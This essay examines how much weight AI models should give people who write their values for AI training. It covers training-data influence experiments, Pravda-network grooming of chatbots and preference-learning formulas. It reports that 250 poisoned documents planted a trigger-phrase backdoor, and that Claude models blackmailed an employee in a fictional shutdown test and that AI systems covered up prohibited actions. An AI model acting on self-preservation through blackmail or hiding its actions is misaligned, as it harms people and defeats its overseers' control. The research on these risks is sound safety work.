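# Whose stated values should an AI model weigh when people write directly for it?

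## People who write for AI, and two meanings of weight

Writing for AI means publishing text so that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will learn from it. Some people do it to pass on facts or to win arguments. A few also write down what they like, want and care about, hoping that future models will take account of it. Most people leave only reviews, complaints and forum posts, from which a careful reader could work out some of what they want, or they leave no text at all. Whether a model should give more weight to the people who wrote their values down depends a lot on what "weight" means, and the word has at least two distinct meanings.

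Deliberate self-documentation is text in which a person sets out their own values or preferences, intending an AI model to learn them. An incidental trace is text or behaviour that a person produced for another purpose but that reveals something about their preferences. A woman's essay on how she would want an AI to care for her parents is deliberate self-documentation if she posts it for future models to learn from. Her one-star review of a noisy hotel is an incidental trace, because it shows that she likes quiet but she only meant to warn other guests.

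### How a person's text gets into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model picks up values from this text without anyone having to mark it as right or wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A pretrained model will practically never continue it with "OK", and will quite often continue it with "morally wrong and unjust", because people mostly write things that their readers will find morally acceptable. A person's blog enters this process as a few more pages to predict, whether or not the person meant it to.

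Post-training is the later stage in which the developer shapes how the model behaves. Human raters may compare answers, and the developer then trains the model towards the ones they preferred. A written statement of values can partly serve the same purpose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that Claude uses the company's document to produce practice conversations, responses in line with the document and rankings of possible responses, all of which Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude. Anyone with a website has some chance of getting their writing into pretraining, but post-training is mostly closed to outsiders because the developer chooses the raters and writes the documents.

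### The writers and their reasons

Dan Kagan-Kans, who surveyed writing for AI in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, November 2025), traces all serious discussion of it to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who saw early that language models would improve greatly as developers made them larger. In *You Should Write More Online* (August 2024), Gwern told people worried about scraping and loss of anonymity that not writing was worse, because "you are erasing yourself (facts, values, preferences, goals, identity)" from future models. He would pay to have his own site in the training data. He also thought that early text might matter most, because later models may learn largely from material that earlier models generated.

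That same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Gwern whether he wanted to nudge the models, as one drop in a bucket, or to make sure that his own values and persona survived somewhere inside them. Gwern said both. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he says "you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth" (a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and a nickname for language models). People cast this vote by writing text that the model has to predict, and values that nobody has expressed in text do not exist for the AI. The voting metaphor is loose, because each voter gets one ballot but a writer can produce any amount of text.

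He also said in the interview that he now tries to write things that are not on record and that no AI could supply for him, such as preferences, desires and judgments. As he put it, "The AI cannot eat ice cream for you." A sufficiently capable model might write his essays but could not decide which flavour he likes.

That August, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reposted Gwern's argument on his blog in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). In January 2025 he took the idea to a general audience in a Bloomberg column with a more practical tone, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. Cowen argues that people should write for AI to teach and persuade the models, since more and more readers will get their information from them. The models might also come to see these writers as important, though he admits this is conjecture.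 Writers might gain a kind of intellectual immortality too, for which he advises recording feelings as well as opinions, including "what upsets you, what you really treasure". He counts anyone who has ever posted on social media as a writer, so he thinks nearly everybody already writes for AI and can choose only whether to do it with care.

Kagan-Kans finds some of this absurd but still takes it seriously. He does not know whether a writer's influence on models will grow or fade, and he compares writing for AI to voting. People vote because they think it matters to express their wishes, even though they don't expect to change the result. He also considers people who would rather be forgotten and who dread a future machine reconstructing them. For them, he says, the only safe course is never to write.

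Others have narrower aims. A November 2024 newsletter letter, *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience*, noted that a few people were posting text for models to read directly, and recommended that software developers keep models in mind as an audience. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books, because books that models don't know will remain obscure. The software blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, treats models only as another way to reach human readers, like a podcast, and thinks trying to shape their personality is pointless. By April 2026 the idea had reached ordinary bloggers. *Public Blog Posts Are Training Data* assumes that opting out mostly fails, and concludes that people may as well write clearly and deliberately, so that models at least take in the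 version they would choose.

### Which motive raises the question of weight

Scott Alexander, a sceptic, offers the most useful sorting of these motives in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* (November 2025), which replied to Kagan-Kans within the month. He lists three aims: to teach AIs what the writer knows, to persuade them by argument, and to let them model the writer closely enough to simulate them later. He objects to something in all three. The only part of the last aim that appeals to him is a "half-formed hope" that an AI able to model him might shift in the direction of his values.

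Only this fourth motive raises the question of weight directly. If a model learns how a piece of software works from someone's notes, the accuracy of those notes has nothing to do with how much their author's wishes should count. Arguments are similar. Alexander's example is an essay in favour of atheism. Its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a model that came to agree with it would not be giving the essayist's wishes any weight. Simulation is mainly a matter of accuracy, though simulating the dead can also raise the question of what the living owe to their wishes. The fourth motive is different because a model serves many people at once. If it moves towards what one of them wants, it may well move away from what another wants, and then somebody has to decide whose wishes prevail.

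This bothered Alexander. He separates values into two layers. The lower layer holds the rules that let people with different aims live together, such as freedom, fairness and mutually beneficial trade. The upper layer is whatever each person adds to those rules. An AI that was already consulting people about their values would presumably have the lower layer, so it would not need his help there, and his upper-layer values are by definition not for imposing on others. He can imagine his values still mattering if an AI had a basic ethical framework with some settings left open and put those settings to an "electorate" of all humans, living and dead. One such setting might be how far to accept what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. But he doubts that there are enough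 such settings to justify a whole writing career as a way to vote, when a short list of moral opinions might do.

That doubt is reasonable. A career's worth of essays would show what Alexander wants in far more detail than a list would, but whether that detail should give him more influence is a separate question.

### Evidential weight and aggregation weight

Value learning means inferring what people want from what they say and do, instead of programming it in. The evidence can be almost anything, including a direct statement, a purchase, or a choice between two answers. Even evidence about a single person can conflict. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it copied her habits, but would save energy if it asked her how cars ought to drive.

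The example comes from Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, which breaks the job of building an AI on society's values into three decisions. Standing settles whose values the system includes. Measurement settles how it finds out what each person values. Aggregation settles how it combines those people into one view that it can act on. He insists that designers have to make all three decisions at the start and cannot leave them to the system, because any procedure for working out who should count must already count somebody. (Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.)

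The last two of these decisions use "weight" in different senses. Evidential weight is how strongly a text should change a model's estimate of what the writer wants. Aggregation weight is how much one person's wants count relative to other people's when a single decision or default must serve them all. A clear letter can have enough evidential weight to settle what its writer wants without giving those wants more aggregation weight.

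A small calculation makes the difference exact. Suppose a model must choose one night-time temperature, cool or warm, for a block of flats. For each option a it could compute

score(a) = Σ wᵢ × E[uᵢ(a) | dᵢ]

The number uᵢ(a) represents how much resident i wants option a (researchers call the rule that assigns these numbers a reward function), and dᵢ is what the model has seen of that resident. E is the model's best estimate of uᵢ(a) given dᵢ. The aggregation weight is wᵢ. Evidential weight is how far a text moves the estimate, and it appears inside the bracket.

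Now suppose every resident has the same aggregation weight of 1, and a wish for cool counts as +1 and a wish for warm as −1. One resident has written a careful letter asking for cool, and the model is 99 per cent sure that she means it, so her expected vote is 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. Her four neighbours have written nothing, and the model guesses from general knowledge that each is 60 per cent likely to want warm. Each neighbour's expected vote is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which makes −0.8 for the four. The total is +0.18, so the block gets cool nights.

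The letter-writer had only one vote, but her preference prevailed over those of four neighbours who probably leaned the other way, because the model had her stated wishes and only estimates of theirs. If it had asked the neighbours and all four had said warm, she would have lost by about three votes. So equal aggregation weights do not guarantee equal influence when the evidence is this uneven, and a writer can gain an advantage without anyone deciding that writers deserve one.

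The separation is harder to maintain if strength of feeling also counts. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The proposal allows a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity to override a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. (Yudkowsky also wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".) If stronger preferences count for more, and a text is evidence of how much its writer cares, writers can gain influence by exaggerating. Baum connects this with tactical voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get a better result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that under common conditions no voting rule can remove the incentive to do this.

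Developers who train models on human ratings already combine people's preferences, though they often don't describe it that way. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish combining possibilities under uncertainty from combining the views of different people. They argue that handing moral questions over to collective preference only moves the moral decisions somewhere harder to see. On that view, a developer who has never thought about how much writers should count has still made that decision in practice.

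### Four possible answers

There are four broad positions on how deliberate writers should count.

1. They count for more. A person who has set down their values gets a larger aggregation weight than a person who has not. Markets already do something comparable, since people who spend more have more effect on what gets made.

2. They count the same. Each person has one equal share in the decision, and a text only improves the model's estimate of what that share should support.

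3. They count for less, because people who know that a model will learn from their words have an interest in exaggerating. This could mean believing the text less, which lowers its evidential weight, or giving the writer a smaller share in the decision. Those are different policies, and someone could accept one and reject the other.

4. They supply information with no say of its own. The model uses what people write to understand what human beings want and why, much as a town planner might read memoirs of life on a housing estate. The decision itself comes from somewhere else, perhaps an actual vote or an ethical rule that the developer has fixed in advance.

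The answer can differ from one use of a model to another. When an assistant works for one user on a matter that affects nobody else, as with Gwern's ice cream, there are no other wishes to weigh against the user's, so the only question is how far to believe what the user wrote.

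## How written text changes a model

A statement of someone's values has no weight as evidence until it reaches a model, which can happen in four ways. The developer may collect it from the web for pretraining. The developer may also select it, or write something like it, for a later stage of training. A chatbot with a search tool may fetch it while answering a question, or a user may paste it into a conversation. Training changes the model itself. Search results and pasted text change only the text the model is given in that conversation, so on their own they don't affect the next person's conversation.

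### Who decides what gets in

A writer who wants their text in a model's pretraining data controls only the first step, which is to publish it where a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) can read it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold roughly 2 billion items. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched that archive for propaganda, and its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) describes how much a page's design affected whether its text was captured. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript. The lab checked several pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media. Those pages load their text with a script, so the archive held only empty shells. Press releases on Glassbridge sites were plain pages, and when given the opening of one, Llama 3.1 405B,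 a large model from Meta, reproduced the rest almost word for word.

Even text archived by Common Crawl may never reach a model, since developers remove duplicates and score pages for quality before training. The archive had nearly 10,000 pages from one site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Goedecke sensibly advises writers to avoid paywalls and pages that need JavaScript, but this only helps get their text into the archive.

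In later training, the developer controls which text the model learns from. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, has Claude as its "primary audience", and Anthropic says the content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. This is also writing for AI, but its author runs the training. People outside the company contributed to the document, so outsiders can have some influence at this stage, but only if the developer lets them.

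With retrieval, the search system picks the pages. This is the quickest way for a new text to reach a model, because nobody has to train a new one first. It is also the easiest to block. DFRLab points out that a developer can block an unwanted site when the model answers, but can only deal with unwanted text in the training data by retraining the model at great expense.

The last route is for a user to give the assistant a letter about her values and ask it to act on them. The developer's rules on whose instructions count still limit what such a letter can do, but a few words in a prompt can change a model's behavior a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Anyone who mainly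 wants her own assistant to know what she likes should probably paste in the letter and not worry about pretraining.

### What one per cent of the training text did

Pretraining is the route that matters for people who want to reach models they will never talk to. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on it. The paper tests whether a model trained on a lot of text about AIs behaving badly will behave badly itself.

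The researchers compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The baseline model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text, then from another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a late stage called "midtraining". For the second model, they removed most discussion of AI and replaced it with other web text. The flagged material made up 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The remaining two models were trained on the baseline text plus artificial documents about how AIs behave, which made up about 1 per cent of the text (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). The documents described AIs that faced a temptation and did the right thing for one model, and AIs that gave in for the other.

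These documents imitated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and science fiction. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users intended. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind on similar situations, nearly 15 million in all. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would spread to questions the documents didn't cover.

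| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The documents about bad behaviour added six points on the questions they matched and none on the others.

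Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline, 9 per cent of the time against 34 per cent. The model that had read about misbehaving AIs had done worse than the baseline before post-training, but now did better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

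This is good evidence that text in pretraining can change what a model does. It is much weaker evidence that people can change a model by writing down their values, because the documents described how AIs behave, not what any particular person wanted. The effect also looks fairly narrow, since the same models hardly differed on a standard test of five broad personality traits. A model could well learn from thousands of stories that AIs do not deceive people, but learn nothing from one man's essay on how he would like to grow old. The experiment did not test whether models learn from essays like that.

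OpenAI has since tried the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares three copies of this model. One was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about misbehaving ones, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety. On the original questions, they still came out in the expected order, though closer together. On tests that looked more like real chats, or that had the model carry out tasks by itself, the two sets of documents made no consistent difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better.

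OpenAI has no good explanation for that last result, which fits poorly with the idea that writing for AI is a kind of vote. A voter knows which side the vote will help, but in both of these experiments some of the text pushed the model the opposite way from what its content would suggest.

### One writer's share

The sums below show how much of the 1 per cent one person could supply. They are based on a very prolific writer who publishes ten million words, which would take about 27 years at a thousand words a day, and on a rate of roughly 1.3 tokens per English word.

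10 million words × 1.3 = 13 million tokens

13 million ÷ 550 billion = 0.0024 per cent of the training text

5.5 billion ÷ 13 million ≈ 420 writers

Matching what Tice and colleagues added would take about 420 people this prolific, all writing on one subject and leaning the same way. Those people would be a coordinated campaign, which raises problems of its own. Tice and colleagues also used a small model. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on about four times as much text. The same writer's share of that text would be about 0.0006 per cent, and matching the 1 per cent would take around 1,700 people.

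These shares are an imperfect measure of influence, because equal amounts of text do not have equal effects. Timing is one reason. Tice and colleagues also tried adding 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs only at the very end of the base model's training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on eleven times as much of this text throughout. It would take only 38 writers, each producing ten million words, to write those 500 million tokens. But the developer chooses what a model is trained on last, so no writer can take advantage of this without the developer.

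Repetition by other people matters too. Goedecke notes that a model's training data contains far more discussion of well-known posts than text from the posts themselves. His example is "glue work", a phrase that the engineer Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded job of coordinating a team. GPT-5 uses the phrase unprompted when someone asks about that kind of work. Ideas can spread this way, but few people seem likely to repeat a stranger's account of how she wants to be treated.

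A text's influence on a model also depends on how much other text covers the same thing. DFRLab cites work that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's AI Security Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters. The documents tied an odd behaviour to a trigger phrase that hardly appears anywhere else, so there was no other text to counteract them. An essay on what people in general should value is likely to have less effect, because so much else has been written on the subject.

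### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to write for AI is probably the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly aims to shape the output of language models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers.

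Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted this figure because NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, several times each and from two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 per cent, and four of those used the links to support disinformation.

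Of those 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's own very specific prompts, and 20 came from prompts about details that only Pravda stories contained, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so the search tool had few pages other than Pravda's to return.

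DFRLab looked at the training data instead. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are still only 0.002 per cent of a single monthly release, close to the ten-million-word writer's share. DFRLab expects them to skew future models on questions of Russian foreign policy. It could not check this, because Llama's training data stops in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. But it did get Llama to recite, nearly word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

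Later tests, on other outlets and other questions, give higher numbers:

- Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported for Euronews on a July 2026 study by the think tank Demos. It took 50 claims from a fake human rights group that the founder of the Wagner mercenary force had set up. Of the answers from five models, 16.6 per cent treated the group's claims as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed them, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked them in some way.
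- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. They repeated contested or false claims in 70 and 71 per cent of 128 answers each. GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, had deliberately chosen topics with a data void, so these are closer to worst cases than to what an ordinary user would meet.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about that year's Latvian election from four AI search assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election came closer, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

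These percentages measure different things, since an assistant can cite a page to debunk it, but they are reasonably consistent. Propaganda appears in answers most often when the question is narrow and few other sources have answered it, and it seems to get there mostly through retrieval. None of these tests shows that the Pravda pages changed a model through its training, though they might have. Someone could find out by testing a base model with more recent training data.

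The campaigns also push factual claims. If a chatbot has only one source on a laboratory in Armenia, it may well repeat what that source says. But a model that finds a statement of values has no obvious reason to adopt those values.

### Lost in the corpus or outthought

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander poses a dilemma for people who hope to persuade AIs by writing. If a model's opinion on religion is a weighted average of everything it has read, his essay on atheism will barely change that opinion, because there is so much older writing. If the model instead thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligent model will think far past anything his essay could add. Writing would make a difference only somewhere between these cases, and he asks what theory of AI motivation would put a model there.

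The arithmetic mostly supports his worry about averages on the big contested questions. He imagines a few savvy people getting around the averaging by publishing 5,000 novels on their theme. Tice and colleagues tested a similar approach. They added 5,219 works of public-domain fiction to midtraining, each rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast AI companion in Huckleberry Finn. The stories came to 880 million tokens, equal to the output of 68 of the ten-million-word writers. They did far worse than the documents written for the test scenarios. The researchers suspect that too much of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model cannot apply the lesson of a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

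A language model predicts what comes next from the text in front of it rather than averaging over its whole corpus, so training text on the same subject affects its prediction much more than text on other subjects. This is why a model could memorize one RT article word for word among billions of pages. An essay on a subject few people have written about can therefore affect what a model writes on that subject more than another essay on God would affect what it writes about God.

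The other half of the dilemma applies well to arguments and much less well to reports of what someone wants. A superintelligent model could find every argument for atheism without help, but it could not work out from first principles how one particular woman wants an AI to care for her parents. It could guess from what similar people want, and a more capable model would guess better, so her statement would lose some of its value over time. But people often differ from others like them, and on those points her statement would remain hard to replace unless the model could ask her. Gwern's remark about ice cream relies on the same fact.

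So statements of personal preference can fit between the two halves of the dilemma, though in fairness to Alexander, the gap is small. Her essay could greatly improve a model's estimate of what she wants, if the model can tell that she wrote it and if a question about her ever comes up. It would hardly change how the model treats everyone else.

### Documents the developer chooses

Alexander and Goedecke both expect developers to take over most of the influence that text has on models. Alexander thinks religion is too sensitive for companies to leave to the training data, so they will train their models to be neutral about it. Even if they didn't, he thinks the other things they trained into a model would also change its religious opinions. Goedecke expects that if writing can shape a model's personality at all, companies will give their models whatever beliefs are most useful to them as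 companies.

Developers can already use written text to influence a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on artificial documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on the usual examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

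Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce blackmail by older Claude models in a fictional test. In the test, an AI learns that a company is about to shut it down and finds evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the employee responsible. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In another experiment, with a smaller Claude model, the gains from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. This differs from what OpenAI found, perhaps because Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character and the later training was also about avoiding harm. OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training.

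The same researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Just 3 million tokens of this, less than a quarter of what the ten-million-word writer would publish, reduced misaligned behaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. It worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the tests. The developer's text came at the right stage of training, in a suitable form, and after careful revision. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent. A writer on the open web can control the form and the revision, but not the stage of training at which the text is used.

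Still, developers' control is far from complete. Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved test scores but not behaviour in separate, broader audits. Anthropic says in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

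A model may rely on what it learned from pretraining text in situations that the developer's later training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains the blackmail. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so when the test put the model in charge of tools and emails, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs, most likely from science fiction. Public writing can therefore still affect how a model acts after the developer has trained it. In this case, though, the effect probably came from a whole genre, built up by many authors who were mostly trying to entertain people.

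The people who select documents for later training influence a model much more directly, and they sometimes let others suggest what to include. Alexander once spoke to a man, well connected at major AI companies, who planned to train models on hundreds of great works, from the Torah to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Alexander argued against the plan for half an hour. The man said he would go ahead anyway and offered to let him recommend books, but Alexander could not think of any.

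## How a learner should read a statement meant for it

A model that receives a text must still work out what the text shows about its writer. With one writer and one learner, all that matters is how strong the evidence is. The model may have a woman's essay on how an AI should care for her parents, her one-star review of a noisy hotel and perhaps years of her purchases. It needs a common scale for comparing them as evidence about her.

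### Behaviour as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one. They treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she is more likely to choose an option the more she wants what it leads to:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here P(c | r) is the probability that someone with reward function r chooses option c, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum covers every option c′ she could have chosen.

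The choice set is the list of options a person could have chosen from. It is explicit when a robot shows someone two routes and asks which is better, but usually the learner has to guess it, and a wrong guess distorts what it infers from the choice. For example, one star is weaker evidence of a terrible stay on a site that offers only one or five stars than on a site that also offers the ratings in between.

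The grounding, ψ, links each option to what would happen as a result. A learner needs it because reward functions assign numbers to outcomes, not to sentences. For the instruction "Do not go over the water", the grounding is the set of routes that avoid the water.

The last ingredient, β, measures how reliably the person chooses what she wants. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she almost always chooses the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average.

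The same formula then covers very different kinds of behaviour:

| What the person did | What she could have done instead | What the learner takes it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one of two routes | Picked the other | That route is better |
| Switched the robot off | Let it carry on | Stopping here is better than what the robot was about to do |
| Told it to avoid the rug | Given another instruction | Routes that stay off the rug are better |
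| Left a carpet untrodden | Left the room in another state | Whatever she did to keep it that way was worth doing |

If a room has a paved path and a pristine carpet, a robot can infer that people have avoided the carpet on purpose, even though it never saw them do so. Jeon and colleagues use this example to explain an idea from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. The carpet is an incidental trace, which Jeon and colleagues call leaked information, while the instruction in this table is a deliberate statement.

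### How much one statement is worth

Suppose a person prefers either A or B by one unit of reward, and the model starts with even odds between the two. It then sees her choose A in passing, in a trace with a β of 1. If she prefers A, the probability of that choice is

e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 ÷ 3.718 = 73 per cent

and if she prefers B, it is 27 per cent. The model should therefore be 73 per cent sure that she prefers A. If she instead writes a careful statement in favour of A, with a β of 3, the same sum gives e³ ÷ (e³ + 1), or 95 per cent.

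When signals are independent, the learner can multiply the odds from each. Three separate traces give odds of 2.718 × 2.718 × 2.718, or about 20 to 1, the same odds as the careful statement gives.

| Evidence | Odds for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| One trace for A | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Three independent traces for A | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| One careful statement for A | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| The statement for A, one trace for B | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
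| The statement for A, four traces for B | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |

On this account, a deliberate statement counts for more than a trace only because it has a higher β, and enough traces can outweigh it. The figure of 3 is an assumption, and whether it fits real statements depends on how well people know what they want.

The traces may deserve less weight than the table gives them, though. Three angry reviews from the same bad week are closer to one trace than to three. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes that people's mistakes are often systematic, because they come from false beliefs or from biases such as putting too much weight on the present. A man who orders dessert every night and regrets it every morning leaves hundreds of traces suggesting he wants it. If the model treats them as independent, it will become almost certain that he wants more dessert,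 even though a single sentence from him about wanting to stop could be better evidence than all of them.

β and the strength of the preference also appear in the formula only as a product, so someone who cares a little and chooses very carefully looks the same as someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. A model can therefore learn from a clear, consistent letter which option its writer prefers without learning how much she prefers it. It would need to know how much if it later had to compare her wishes with her neighbours'. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that this way of modelling people assumes complete preferences, meaning that they can rank any two options. The letter's writer may have no view on many questions about the far future.

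### Choosing to write at all

A person who can communicate in several ways also chooses which one to use. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and apply their formula to it as well. In their simulation, a person watched a robot cross a grid with lava and could either correct its path or switch it off. If she switched it off instead of correcting it, the learner could be more confident that lava was bad, and if she corrected it instead, the learner inferred that reaching the goal mattered to her. A learner that accounted for the meta-choice ruled out more wrong reward functions than one that ignored it.

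Writing for AI is also a meta-choice, since the writer could have left the model to infer her wishes from her reviews and purchases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people in every 1,000 have unusual wishes about old age, which a model would guess wrongly. If one in ten of them writes about it, and one in fifty of everyone else does, there are 20 writers with unusual wishes and 16 with ordinary ones. Knowing that someone has written therefore raises the probability that her wishes are unusual from 20 to 56 per cent, even before the model reads the text. Knowing that someone hasn't written lowers it only to 19 per cent, because few people in either group write.

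This inference can go badly wrong. In the simulations, a learner that read meaning into a choice of feedback that the person had made at random ended up with very inaccurate beliefs. Misjudging how well the person chose did much less harm, as long as she had chosen with some care. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who seem bad at choosing between kinds of feedback, and they limit it to deliberate communication. A hotel guest who posts a review has probably never thought of writing an essay for a language model, so a model should be very slow to conclude that she is content with its guesses because she hasn't written one.

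### Literal and pedagogic readers

A writer who knows that a model is learning from her may choose what to write for its effect on the model. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask how much a learner should rely on this. They describe two kinds of human and two kinds of robot, which here can be a writer and a reader:

- The literal human simply acts to get what she wants.
- The literal reader assumes that the human is literal.
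- The pedagogic human acts so that a literal reader will learn what she wants.
- The pedagogic reader assumes that the human is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot does not know whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it watches a person take a walk. If the grass is forbidden, both a literal human and a pedagogic human keep to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, the literal human is equally likely to take either, but the pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

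Now the robot sees someone keep to the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal reader gives "the grass is forbidden" a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + ½) = 2/3

When a person keeps to the pavement, a pedagogic reader assigns a probability of 1 to the grass being forbidden, because a teacher who knew that the grass was allowed would have walked on it. If the person was teaching, the literal reader's conclusion is right but too weak. If she just preferred the pavement that day, the pedagogic reader may be certain of something false.

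Some invented payoffs show the disadvantage of reading literally. Suppose the human and the reader both score 1 if the reader then treats the grass correctly, 0 if it treats it incorrectly, and 0.7 if it stops to ask. After seeing the pavement walk, the literal reader asks, because a certain 0.7 is better than a two-thirds chance of 1. The pedagogic reader sees no need to ask.

| | Literal reader | Pedagogic reader |
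|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.775 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game in which the human and the reader share the same payoff. Write U for that payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, and R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic reader. Then

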